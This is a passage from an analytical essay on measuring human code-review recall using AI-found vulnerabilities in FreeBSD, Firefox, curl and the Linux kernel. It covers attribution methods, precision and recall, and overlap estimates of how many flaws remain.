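The security company Tenable had found the mistake in Kerberos by 2007, and MIT published a fix on 4 September that year. The fix still allowed data to run 32 bytes past the end of the space set aside for it, apparently because it didn't account for the 32 bytes already in use. Three people at the University of Michigan and Sun Microsystems spotted the error, and MIT published a corrected version the next day. So human reviewers caught a subtler version of this flaw within about a day, once they knew which routine to read.

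The failure was in not carrying the fix over to FreeBSD. MIT warned that other companies' programs might be vulnerable if they used its library, but that warning wouldn't obviously apply to a project with its own copy of similar code. People did connect the flaw to some other software. Positive Technologies' *PT-2007-1069* (2007) lists an NFS library for Linux among the programs affected by the Kerberos flaw.

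Carlini's replies to flyingpenguin, as the blog reports them, don't address the earlier fix. He confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview had found the flaw. He had pointed a search setup built for Linux at FreeBSD and let the model work. He also noted that Anthropic had presented the case mainly to show that the model could exploit a flaw, not that it could detect one.

flyingpenguin goes further than Rival Security and claims that the model only retrieved the 2007 fix from its training data. This is possible but the post doesn't establish it. It infers it from the likelihood that the data included the fix. The same post reports that AISLE, the firm that found many of the OpenSSL flaws, tested eight freely available models on this flaw and that all eight detected it. A missing length check is a familiar enough mistake that a model could recognise it without remembering this particular example.

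The older advisory weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. Carlini and colleagues say that when a model finds a previously unknown flaw, the discovery must be genuine because the flaw can't have been in its training data. Nobody had written a report about the flaw in FreeBSD, but the training data could have included a description of the same mistake in almost identical code.

Whether the model remembered anything matters little for measuring human review. FreeBSD's kernel still contained a serious flaw for 17 years, and it is fair to count that as a miss by its developers. But it isn't evidence that people find this kind of mistake hard to see, because a large part of the problem was that the people who knew about the flaw weren't the ones maintaining FreeBSD's copy of the code.

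### Tracing a flaw back from its fix

Researchers who study thousands of flaws can't investigate each one like this. They usually start from the fix, because it tends to be listed in security records, and work backwards to the change that introduced the flaw. The standard automatic method is SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. It starts from the lines that a fix deleted or altered, as Shi and colleagues did when dating the OpenBSD flaws, and then picks the most recent earlier change to those lines.

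The two versions of the FreeBSD mistake show how much SZZ's result depends on how the fix is written. Anthropic suggested enlarging the 128-byte buffer. That alters the faulty line, so SZZ would find the change that added it. MIT left the buffer alone and added a length check before the copying. The only existing line it removed from the routine was a harmless one, which it moved slightly higher. SZZ would trace that line, and would find the right change only if the same change had added both lines.

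The method has trouble with the other cases too. If a fix only adds lines, SZZ has nothing to trace. If someone has since changed the indentation of a faulty line, a simple search may stop at that edit, even though it didn't affect the program's behaviour. FFmpeg's log for March 2026 includes a change of this kind. The history of one project also can't show that a mistake came from another, so a search in FreeBSD's kernel would end with Rabson's change in 2008. And SZZ looks for a faulty line, but FFmpeg's flaw came from both a choice made in 2003 and a rework in 2010.

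Yang and colleagues therefore call automatic attribution unreliable. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found that such tools struggle to identify the changes that introduced vulnerabilities, and Risse and Böhme, who found that AI agents do better but still make mistakes. Yang and colleagues used an AI agent themselves, but accepted its answers only after further checks.

### How labelling errors distort recall

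Errors in dates and in the record of earlier finds can make an estimate of human recall too high or too low. If people read flawed code on 200 occasions and reported the flaw on 50 of them, their recall was 25%. Each of the other rows in the table shows the recall a researcher would calculate after making one kind of error.

| Error | Reported flaws and readings counted | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
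| None | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Start dates too early: 100 readings of still-harmless code count as misses | 50 of 300 | 17% |
| Start dates too late: 80 real misses drop out | 50 of 120 | 42% |
| 20 of the finds count as misses | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| 20 of the misses count as finds | 70 of 200 | 35% |

Dating FFmpeg's vulnerability to 2003 would blame people who read the code before it was dangerous. Dating it to a later edit that only changed the indentation would excuse everyone who read the vulnerable code before that edit. Tenable's find means that the FreeBSD flaw is not proof that nobody had ever recognised the mistake. Niedermayer fixed a similar problem in the same FFmpeg table in 2010, but that does not show that he found this flaw.

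If researchers ask reviewers to examine the change that introduced a flaw but pick the wrong change, the code the reviewers see may not contain the flaw. The test would then record a miss, even though no reviewer could have found the flaw there.

In a large sample, some of these errors may cancel out. But an automatic method tends to make the same mistake repeatedly, and adding more flaws to the sample won't correct that.

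## Firefox: hundreds of hidden flaws found in a few months

AI models found hundreds of flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser within a few months. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says the code had already been through decades of fuzzing, regular security review and static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. Mozilla also pays outsiders who report security flaws. Because so many flaws were found in one program, Firefox seems a better case than OpenBSD or FFmpeg for measuring how much this checking missed.

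### From 22 fixes to 423

Anthropic first gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 old versions of Firefox and asked it to find vulnerabilities that people had already found and publicly catalogued. The model found a high percentage of them (Anthropic doesn't say how high), but its training data might have included descriptions of some, so the researchers moved on to the current version. Within twenty minutes the model reported a memory flaw in the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. Over two weeks the researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

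All 112 proved real, but only 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 were ordinary bugs. Some were assertion failures, which occur when a check written into the code fails because a developer's assumption was false. Fuzzers often find those too. If the aim was to find vulnerabilities, precision was about 20% rather than 100%.

Firefox 148 fixed the 22 flaws. Mozilla then built its own system to search for more and got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

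Mozilla says it usually made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. The monthly figures Willison gives from Mozilla's chart range from 17 to 31 and total 258 for the year. Mozilla made 61 fixes in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, so it made more in April alone than in all of 2025.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* breaks down the 423 flaws. Mozilla announced 271 of them with Firefox 150, people outside Mozilla reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Mozilla says those 111 split roughly into thirds, which gives the approximate figures below.

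| How people found the flaws fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, announced with Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

A better model doesn't explain the whole increase. Fuzzing and other methods (the fourth row) accounted for about 37 fixes, more than Mozilla made from all sources in any month of 2025, and outside reports had also risen sharply. People may have been searching harder, or some of the outsiders may have been using AI too.

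### How Mozilla confirms a flaw

Mozilla had tried older language models on its code, but they raised too many false alarms. In the newer system, Mozilla tells the model that a particular part of the code contains a bug and instructs it to find the bug and confirm it by building a test that triggers it. Many copies run at once, each on a different file. Mozilla then discards duplicates of known problems, and people judge how serious each remaining flaw is, fix it and check the fix. Over 100 people contributed code to this work.

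The test matters more than the model's explanation. A developer of Firefox's JavaScript engine wrote on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, that the explanations are usually "subtly wrong in important ways". The developer still had to work out the right fix for each flaw, but knew the flaw was real because the test crashed the browser.

This reliance on crashes affects which flaws the system finds. A Mozilla engineer in the same discussion said that the system only looks for crashes, and that well over 90% of the flaws came with a test that triggered them. Another participant, who reviews Firefox code, said on Hacker News that the findings lean towards memory corruption because those flaws are the easiest to confirm. AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool, confirms them. Mozilla employee mozdeco (2026) wrote that almost all the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found showed evidence of memory corruption.

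Flaws reported by outsiders look more varied. Mozilla (2026) lists the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154, released in August. The first three, all high-severity and reported by outsiders, are an escape from the sandbox (the low-permission process in which Firefox runs each site's code), a failure to keep websites apart and a privilege escalation. All three kinds of flaw can occur without a memory error. SecurityWeek's *Chrome, Firefox Updates Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* counts six privilege escalations among the release's 20 high-severity flaws, and six use-after-free errors, a common kind of memory flaw.

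Mozilla had been searching with AI for six months by then. Some of the flaws may have been new, and some of the outsiders may have used AI themselves. Still, Mozilla's system seems to have been missing flaws that don't cause crashes. The 271 flaws therefore reveal a fair amount about the memory errors that earlier checks missed, but very little about code that runs smoothly and does the wrong thing, which is where human reviewers matter most.

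### What a reader would have had to notice

Mozilla published reports of twelve of the flaws and says it chose them somewhat arbitrarily. It gives ages for only two, 20 years and 15 years, which is too few to show that most of the 271 were that old.

The 20-year-old flaw is in Firefox's support for XSLT, a language for turning structured data into web pages. Firefox stores the results of certain lookups in a table. While one lookup was using an entry, it could start another lookup. The second lookup could make Firefox reorganise the table and free the memory that held the old copy. The first lookup would then keep using an address in the freed memory.

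Each of these steps is normal programming. To see the danger, a reader had to know that one lookup can start another and that a lookup can move the table, and then notice that the code still held the old address. Experienced reviewers look for this pattern, but they have to suspect that the second lookup is possible, and the line that causes it may look like any other function call.

The 15-year-old flaw involves the HTML legend element, which puts a caption on a group of form fields. The model triggered it by combining unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser. Its test used the limit on how deeply functions can call each other, the way Firefox frees groups of objects that refer only to one another, and extra properties that a page's own script can attach to an element. Someone reviewing the caption code would have had little reason to think about any of these, let alone all of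 them together.

A third flaw is more like the one in FFmpeg's slice table. A cell in an HTML table can span several rows, and Firefox caps the number a page can request so that it fits in 16 bits. A value of zero is within the cap, but it makes the cell continue to the last row, so the real span depends on the length of the table. In a table of more than 65,535 rows, the span no longer fitted in 16 bits.

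Fuzzers missed this flaw for years, although the test that triggers it is very small. Human readers could easily have missed it too, because a reviewer checking whether the code had a limit would have seen that it did. But finding this flaw takes much less knowledge than finding the caption flaw. Anyone who remembered the special meaning of zero and asked what happens with very long tables could have found it in an afternoon.

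### Why the catalogue credited Claude with only three

When Firefox 150 came out, some readers doubted the figure of 271 vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that the official list had just over 40 entries and credited only three to Claude. It inferred that many of the 271 were probably minor or didn't qualify for an entry.

Mozilla explained that it groups the flaws its own staff find. Three grouped entries for Firefox 150 covered 154, 55 and 107 flaws. The total of 316 included the 271 and others that staff had found by other means. The three separate entries that named Claude were for flaws that Anthropic had reported a couple of months earlier, so they weren't part of the 271.

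Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual and complicated first. The other 11 were low, a category for annoyances such as a harmless crash.

Mozilla bases a flaw's rating on the kind of crash and assumes that someone who tried hard enough could exploit any flaw of that kind, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown how to attack the flaw. An engineer on Hacker News acknowledged that not all of the 271 were exploitable, but said that Mozilla had applied the same standard for years. If the standard is generous, it also inflated the 2025 figures, so the jump between the two years is still real.

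The grouping also makes it hard to measure human review, because flaws found by outsiders normally get an entry each, while dozens found by Mozilla staff can share one. Counting entries would therefore greatly understate what Mozilla's own checks had caught. Some other browser makers don't create entries for their own finds at all.

### After April

In the autumn Mozilla changed how it counts flaws. It now publishes a separate advisory for each memory flaw its staff find, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn that the number of catalogue entries is not a reliable measure of security, partly because companies don't have to create entries for flaws they find themselves.

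Recent totals are therefore hard to compare. Firefox 154 had 58 entries in August, but MalwareTips notes that four of them were groups. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports 77 flaws, and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 for the next release, on 27 October. The rise from 58 to 167 could come largely from the new way of counting.

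*Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has made over seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same months of 2025. If that period runs to the end of October and Mozilla counted as it did for its chart, the total is nearly 1,400. February, March and April account for 560 of these, which leaves more than 800 for the following six months, or roughly 140 a month.

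The pace dropped after April but stayed at about six times the 2025 average. The flaws didn't obviously become less severe. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 in Firefox 159 as high severity, or 65%, almost the same share as among the 271. By late October there was little sign that Mozilla was running out of flaws to find, though it may still prove right in its April claim that defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all". Some of the flaws may also be new, since Mozilla now checks recent changes as well as old code.

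### What the surge says about earlier checking

At its 2025 pace, Mozilla would have needed more than five years to fix 1,400 flaws. Its earlier methods had clearly left many flaws in the code.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how well those methods worked on released code. Mozilla fixed 258 security flaws in 2025. If the 271 in Firefox 150 were all in the code that year, fuzzing, staff inspection and outside reports found at most 258 of 529 flaws, or 49%. Most of the 271 probably were, since Mozilla calls them latent. The true share is probably a good deal lower, because later searches found hundreds more flaws and some are still there.

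But this is the share found in one year, among flaws that had already got past code review. Nobody knows how many flaws reviewers had caught over two decades, and the surge would look the same whether they had caught 2,000 or 50,000.

Mozilla's system discards any flaw that Mozilla already knows about, but Mozilla has not published the number of these duplicates. That number would show how far the AI searches overlap with the older methods. A large overlap would suggest that the older methods had been finding most of what the AI could find.

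### Experts' ability and experts' time

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote in Mozilla's April announcement that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the team had seen. Such researchers reason through the source code to find flaws that fuzzers miss, but there are few of them and the work is slow. On this view, the flaws survived because experts lacked the time, rather than the ability, to find them.

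Some evidence supports this. Mozilla has spent years studying reports from the best researchers, so its staff know what they can do. The JavaScript developer on Hacker News also thought the flaws the AI found looked more like those found by a person reading the code than those found by a fuzzer. Both a human reader and a model start from an assumption in the code and look for ways it could be false.

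However, Mozilla's staff made this judgement after they had a test that crashed the browser and a description of the cause, when almost any flaw looks findable. The caption flaw makes sense once someone has listed the conditions that trigger it, but it is much less clear whether a researcher who started with only the source code would have thought of that combination.

A fair test would give experts the old code without telling them where the flaws were, then count how many they found in a fixed time. Mozilla hasn't reported running such a test. Anthropic did roughly the reverse when it asked its model to find vulnerabilities that people had already discovered. Holley's statement is an informed opinion about what experts could do, and it covers only elite researchers, a small minority of the people who review code.

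If Holley is right, the shortage of time is easy to believe. If an expert needed one day to read a file closely, the nearly 6,000 files that Anthropic scanned in two weeks would take one person about 24 working years. A team of twelve could finish in two years, but developers would have changed much of the code by then. The estimate also assumes that the expert can judge each file by itself, which wouldn't have worked for the caption flaw.

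Limited time and limited ability can lead reviewers to miss the same share of flaws. Suppose experts catch 80% of the flaws in code they read closely but only have time to read a tenth of it. They find 8% of all the flaws. They would also find 8% if they read 80% of the code but caught only a tenth of the flaws there. Doubling their time would raise the share to 16% in the first case, but reading all the remaining code would raise it to only 10% in the second.

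The published flaws suggest that Firefox had both problems. An expert could probably have found the table flaw in an afternoon, but even a good one might have missed the caption flaw after a week of looking.

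## curl: one program searched again and again by different AI tools

Most of the Firefox flaws came from one organisation's search with a few related models. By contrast, several AI tools have searched, one after another, the code of curl, a much smaller program. Its developers also publish when each known vulnerability entered the code and when they fixed it.

### A small program with many readers

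curl transfers data over the internet. People can run it as a command, but most use it without knowing, because other programs contain its library, libcurl. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all run it. In May 2026 it had 176,000 lines of C, leaving out blank ones. Developers had written or rewritten each line about four times on average, and 573 people had contributed to the code then in use.

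curl's developers have fuzzed it for years and run several static analysers on it. Outsiders search it too. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2025), counts almost 600 security reports in just over six years. A team of seven experienced maintainers judged them and dismissed most. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, he also counts five external audits, the latest by AISLE.

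The curl project's table of vulnerabilities, *CVEs*, lists the severity of each one and the first and last versions it affected. The project's machine-readable records also identify the change that introduced each flaw and credit the finder. Maintainers who know the code well work out when a flaw was introduced as they write it up, so their dates are probably more accurate than those from an automatic method such as SZZ.

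Stenberg wrote in early 2026 that the average curl vulnerability is eight years old when someone reports it. His post was about a flaw that had lasted a record 24.97 years. In June, curl fixed an even older one, CVE-2026-8932, which had been there since version 7.7, according to OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. Version 7.7 predates 7.7.2, which came out in April 2001, so the flaw was more than 25 years old.

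The flaw is low-severity and easy to miss when reading the code. libcurl keeps connections open so that later transfers can reuse them, after checking that the new transfer has the same settings as the old one. The check left out some settings for client certificates, which users present to prove their identity to a server, so libcurl could reuse a connection it should have rejected.

The comparisons in that check were all correct, but one was missing. To notice this, a reader had to know all the relevant settings and compare them with the code. Developers made similar mistakes elsewhere in curl, and two of the nine vulnerabilities they fixed in September also involved wrongly reused connections.

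### From the first AI tools to an empty list

AI tools began to make a difference to curl in the second half of 2025. Over eight to ten months, findings from AISLE's system, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security led developers to merge 200 to 300 bug fixes. Probably a dozen or more of these findings were vulnerabilities, so the great majority were ordinary bugs.

In May 2026 someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to scan curl and sent the developers a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

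Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing, since the earlier tools had each led to more fixes. But as he acknowledged, those tools ran first, when there were more bugs to find and easier ones, and developers had fixed many of them before the model scanned the code. The model's result also came from a single scan. We therefore can't judge which tool was better by comparing the counts.

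On 24 June curl fixed eighteen vulnerabilities, then a record for one release. At least twelve of them were already in the version released before the scan, so the model had missed at least eleven. AISLE (2026) says that Stenberg's post about the Mythos report set off a wave of research, and claims to have found six of the eighteen. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits also spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and found 22 issues. The curl team had confirmed one of these as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, a weekly email.

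In July the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. The monthly count of reports would therefore fall to almost nothing, although the code was no safer than in June.

Reports were slow to pick up again. In a weekly email, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026*, wrote that few were coming in and that the team had confirmed no new vulnerabilities that week. The next day, Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more and that Codex Security showed an empty list.

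AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. The security team quickly accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all low severity. The main account of this episode is a post on AISLE's own site, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). The title is unfair to the other two tools, which had both found flaws in curl before but found no more in August.

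According to the project's own records, though, all six flaws were in the code when Mythos scanned curl in May, and were still there when both tools found nothing in August. Stenberg (2026), in *curl 8.22.0*, lists them among the nine vulnerabilities that curl fixed on 2 September. According to curl's table, each of the six had entered the code by version 8.14.0, well before the May scan.

### The worst flaw was a young one

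By mid-September 2026, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities for the year and had another 20 waiting, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 18, 2026*. In May, the developers had projected 55 for the whole year.

On 7 October, Stenberg (2026) warned users in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would fix 22 flaws, one of them high severity. curl had published only two others at that level since 2021. Two more flaws arrived before the release on 14 October, bringing the final number to 24 and the project's total to 239, according to *curl 8.23.0* (Stenberg, 2026). Apart from the high-severity flaw, the release fixed 23 low-severity ones.

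The high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-92392, was in curl's code for HTTP/2, a protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. libcurl keeps a record of each transfer. When an upload ended early, libcurl could mark the transfer as finished and then try to send the rest of the data. That attempt could leave behind a reference to the transfer's record, and the program later freed the record. Each step looks reasonable by itself, so to find the flaw, a reader had to consider what trying to send data could still do after the transfer was marked as finished.

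Luna Tong at Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner, the company's tool for searching open-source projects, and reported it on 15 September. An attacker could in principle use the flaw to run code on the victim's machine, but Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, considers a crash much more likely.

The flaw was 19 months old, having first appeared in version 8.12.0 in February 2025, according to *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News. The most serious curl flaw in three years was therefore much younger than average, and the record-breaking one from 2001 was minor. At least five of the eighteen vulnerabilities fixed in June, and two of the nine fixed in September, were introduced even later, after version 8.12.0.

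Recently introduced flaws are better evidence about current reviewing than old ones. A mistake from 2001 got past whatever checks a small hobby project had at the time, whereas the HTTP/2 mistake got into curl despite paid audits, continuous fuzzing and an experienced team.

At least one AI search also missed it. The May report covered the HTTP/2 code and listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, although this one had been there for 15 months. The tool that eventually found it came from the same company. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said which model OSS Scanner uses, so the difference could come from a better model, better instructions or more runs.

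### More than crashes

The curl findings are more varied than Mozilla's, which were nearly all memory errors because Mozilla's system looked for crashes. By mid-November 2026, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. A memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them, or 17%. In many of the others, curl did the wrong thing without crashing, such as sending a password to the wrong server.

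Sanitizers don't help with such semantic flaws, but Stenberg has noticed that AI tools can often work out what curl is supposed to do. They can spot a comment that doesn't match the code below it, or code that departs from a protocol's published rules. Human reviewers can make the same comparisons, but curl supports more than two dozen protocols, and checking every line this way would take an enormous amount of time.

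Recent flaws in curl can no longer be sorted into those found by people and those found by AI. In October Stenberg wrote that hundreds of reports had come in over the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. An expert who uses an AI tool to check a suspicion may get the same kind of credit as a novice who forwards whatever the tool produces.

### What an empty list is worth

A scan can easily find nothing in a program that still has many flaws, even if the same tool has found flaws there before. Suppose 20 vulnerabilities remain, and each scan has an independent 5% chance of finding any given one. The chance that a scan misses all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

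Real scans are less tidy than this. If a tool always misjudges a piece of code in the same way, running it again won't help, and its list of flaws could stay empty for months. In both cases, an empty list means this tool, used this way, has stopped finding flaws.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use AI findings as ground truth for measuring human reviewers. curl had published 170 vulnerabilities by the end of 2025. The table shows what share of all known vulnerabilities those 170 made up at different points in 2026.

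| Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities published so far | Share published before 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May | 188 | 90% |
| After the June release | 206 | 83% |
| After the September release | 215 | 79% |
| After the October release | 239 | 71% |

A researcher who treated the May list as complete might have concluded that people had found 90% of curl's vulnerabilities before 2026. Five months later, the same calculation gave 71%, because more of the vulnerabilities people had missed were now known.

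These percentages don't estimate the share of flaws that human reviewers find. AI tools had found some of the 170 in late 2025, a few of the later flaws may have been new in 2026, and none of the figures include flaws that reviewers caught before release. The true share is also likely to be lower than 71%, since the team had confirmed about a dozen more vulnerabilities by mid-November and there was no sign that reports would soon stop.

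An incomplete list can also distort precision, so Yang and colleagues didn't treat every unlisted report as a false alarm. Checking each one by hand would solve the problem but take a lot of expert time, which curl's maintainers had run out of.

### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

In late October curl signed up for regular scans by OSS Scanner. On 5 November Anthropic sent the first results, which listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. The tool had rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium severity and the rest as low.

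According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team accepted five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs. In the last, the tool flagged correct code, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

As with Anthropic's Firefox reports, precision depends on what counts as a correct report.

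| What counts as a correct report | Correct reports out of 45 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any real problem in the code | 41 | 91% |
| A vulnerability by curl's rules | 5 | 11% |
| A vulnerability of medium severity or higher | 0 | 0% |

Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many things as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the reports, compared with about 43% of those curl had received earlier in the year.

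Some of that difference comes from curl, whose maintainers decided to raise the bar for low severity after being overwhelmed by new reports, at one point in October about ten a day. Many of the reports described strange combinations of options that no real program was likely to use. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that people should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly from 26 October, and personally planned to reject more claims about flaws that don't hurt any users. The team had considered dismissing all low-severity flaws, but another body could still have given them catalogue entries on appeal.

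This was a sensible response to the workload, but it means the same report could have counted as a vulnerability in spring and as an ordinary bug in November. Unless someone judges the 36 bugs again under the old rules, we can't know how much of the scan's low precision came from the tool and how much from the new rules. If ten of them would have qualified as vulnerabilities in spring, precision would have been 33% instead of 11%.

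The same choice affects recall. Suppose a program has 80 flaws that could realistically harm someone and 120 that need a bizarre combination of settings. Its reviewers caught 60 of the realistic ones and 20 of the bizarre ones. Their recall is 40% if every flaw counts (80 of 200), but 75% if only the realistic ones do (60 of 80).

The second figure may well be better for a user deciding whether to trust curl, since a reviewer who ignores a flaw that will never matter has arguably done the right thing. But for someone who wants to know how often experts notice subtle errors, the bizarre flaws are relevant too, and leaving them out would make the experts look more observant than they are. Researchers can be misled if they compare figures from before and after a change in which flaws are counted without realising that the change happened.

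Counts of vulnerabilities also leave out most of what the AI tools find. In September AISLE sent curl a separate batch of 160 issues that it said were not vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*, wrote that most were real bugs, and the developers started fixing the ones they cared about. Human reviewers had missed these bugs too, but any study that relies on the catalogue of vulnerabilities will leave them out.

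### Estimating the total from overlap

No single search finds every flaw, but the overlap estimate, the method behind Geer's marked frogs, compares several searches to estimate how many flaws remain. Researchers have applied it to software inspections since the early 1990s.

Suppose one finder reports 20 flaws, a second reports 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second finder caught 10 of the first finder's 20, which suggests that the second finder catches about half of all flaws. If 15 is half, the total is 30. In general, one multiplies the two counts and divides by the number in common:

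20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two have found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about five of the estimated 30 remain undiscovered. By the same estimate, the first finder's recall is 67% (20 of 30) and the second's is 50% (15 of 30). The method is attractive because it doesn't require a complete list of flaws.

Software inspections suit it well because several reviewers read the same document separately and list the faults they find before comparing notes. The document stays the same until everyone has finished, and the organisers have each reviewer's full list.

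The estimate is reliable only if the second finder is no more likely to find the flaws the first found than the ones it missed. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. Suppose the program really has 60 flaws, and 30 of them are of a kind that neither finder ever notices. The two lists could be the same as before, so the estimate would still be 30, and the first finder's recall would appear to be 67% when it was really 33%.

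Even when finders have no blind spots and work independently, the estimate can be too low if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and two finders each have an 80% chance of catching any of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of catching any of the 50 hard ones. On average, each will report 45 flaws (40 easy and 5 hard). They will have about 32.5 in common, nearly all of them easy, which gives an estimate of 62 flaws instead of 100. Each finder's recall would appear to be 72%, but it is really 45%.

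Inspection researchers have published versions of the method that allow for flaws of unequal difficulty and reviewers of unequal skill. These can help in a case like the last one, where both finders catch at least a few hard flaws, but they can't do much about flaws that nobody ever finds, because those flaws aren't on either list.

AI tools may well share blind spots with people and with each other, since models learn from code and security reports that people wrote. In May, Stenberg said that the AI tools had found new examples of familiar mistakes in curl, but no new kinds of mistake. This could be because curl has no other kinds, or because neither people nor AI tools know how to look for them.

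The estimate can also be too high. If two finders concentrate on different parts of a program, their lists will overlap little, however good the finders are. If they found 20 and 15 flaws but only two were on both lists, the estimate would rise to 150. Failing to notice that two reports describe the same flaw also raises the estimate.

### Why curl's record gives no clean overlap

curl's public record doesn't give a clean overlap between any two finders, which this method needs, although a small program searched so many times otherwise seems ideal for it.

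The main reason is that developers fix flaws between searches. Once they had fixed what the 2025 tools found, Mythos couldn't find those flaws in May, even if it would have caught every one in the older code. That alone would bring the overlap between an early search and a later one close to zero and make the estimated total far too high. Developers also add new code, so a later tool may find flaws that didn't exist during the earlier search.

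Later searches also build on earlier ones. Stenberg says that when curl announces a batch of fixes, many researchers feed them to AI models and look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Flaws found this way are not independent discoveries, because the search started from someone else's find.

Several parties reported the same OpenSSL flaws in 2026, and Linux kernel maintainers have also received duplicate reports, but duplicates alone are not enough for the estimate. It requires everything that each finder found, including the flaws that only one of them reported, and someone has to judge all the reports by the same rules. At curl, those rules changed in the middle of the year.

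A usable experiment would give the same version of curl to several AI tools and several human auditors, with none seeing the others' results, and have one panel judge every report. In May, a reader suggested something similar, which was to run Mythos on an older version of curl and compare it with the other tools. Stenberg preferred to leave that to someone else and keep improving curl.

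## The Linux kernel: how long flaws last and why the average misleads

curl's maintainers work out by hand when each of their vulnerabilities began, which is manageable for a couple of hundred. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and many of the world's servers, has a similar record for more than 100,000 flaws. With that many, researchers can ask how long a flaw usually lasts. It is tempting to treat the answer as a measure of how well people check the code.

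### Fixes that name their cause

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line to the description of the fix, giving the identifier of the change that introduced the bug. The developer who has just tracked down the mistake usually writes this line, so it should be more reliable than an automatic search such as SZZ.

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected every such line from April 2005, when the kernel's history in the version-control system git begins, to January 2026. This produced 125,183 pairs, each matching a fix to the change that introduced the flaw. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years, but the median was 0.7 years, or about eight months. Most flaws were fixed quickly, but a minority of very old ones raised the mean. Of all the flaws, 13.5% lasted over five years and 4.2% over ten.

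Qu sometimes calls these flaws vulnerabilities, but developers use the tag for any kind of bug, and only 158 of the records mention a CVE number. The tag also appears in only about 28% of the changes whose descriptions mention a fix, and Qu suspects that the tagged changes cover the more serious bugs.

The oldest flaw, a buffer overflow in code for managing network cards, lasted 20.7 years. The git history was 20.7 years old when Qu searched it, so no measured lifetime could be much longer. Any flaw already in the code in April 2005 is dated from then, even if it is older. Alexopoulos and colleagues left such flaws out of their hand-checked dates for this reason.

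Qu examines in detail another flaw, which lasted 19 years in netfilter, the kernel's code for filtering network traffic. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using each connection record and frees the record when the count reaches zero. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock (operations waiting for each other forever) by removing a step that lowered one of these counts. After that change, in one rare case, the code raised the count twice but lowered it only once, so the kernel never freed the record.

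Anyone reviewing that change would naturally have checked that the deadlock was gone. The new mistake had no visible effect in normal use. Even in 2025, the developer who fixed it had to run one test in a loop for about 20 minutes to make it appear.

### Why the fixes from 2025 look older

Qu first analysed 9,876 fixes, all from 2025, and found that the flaws had lasted a mean of 2.8 years instead of 2.1. The median was 1.0 year, and 19.4% of the flaws had lasted over five years. She concluded that this sample was biased because it contained many very old flaws that people had finally found.

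But the full history is also biased. A flaw fixed in 2008 can have a recorded lifetime of at most three years, while one fixed in 2025 can have 20. The early years therefore contribute many short lifetimes and no long ones.

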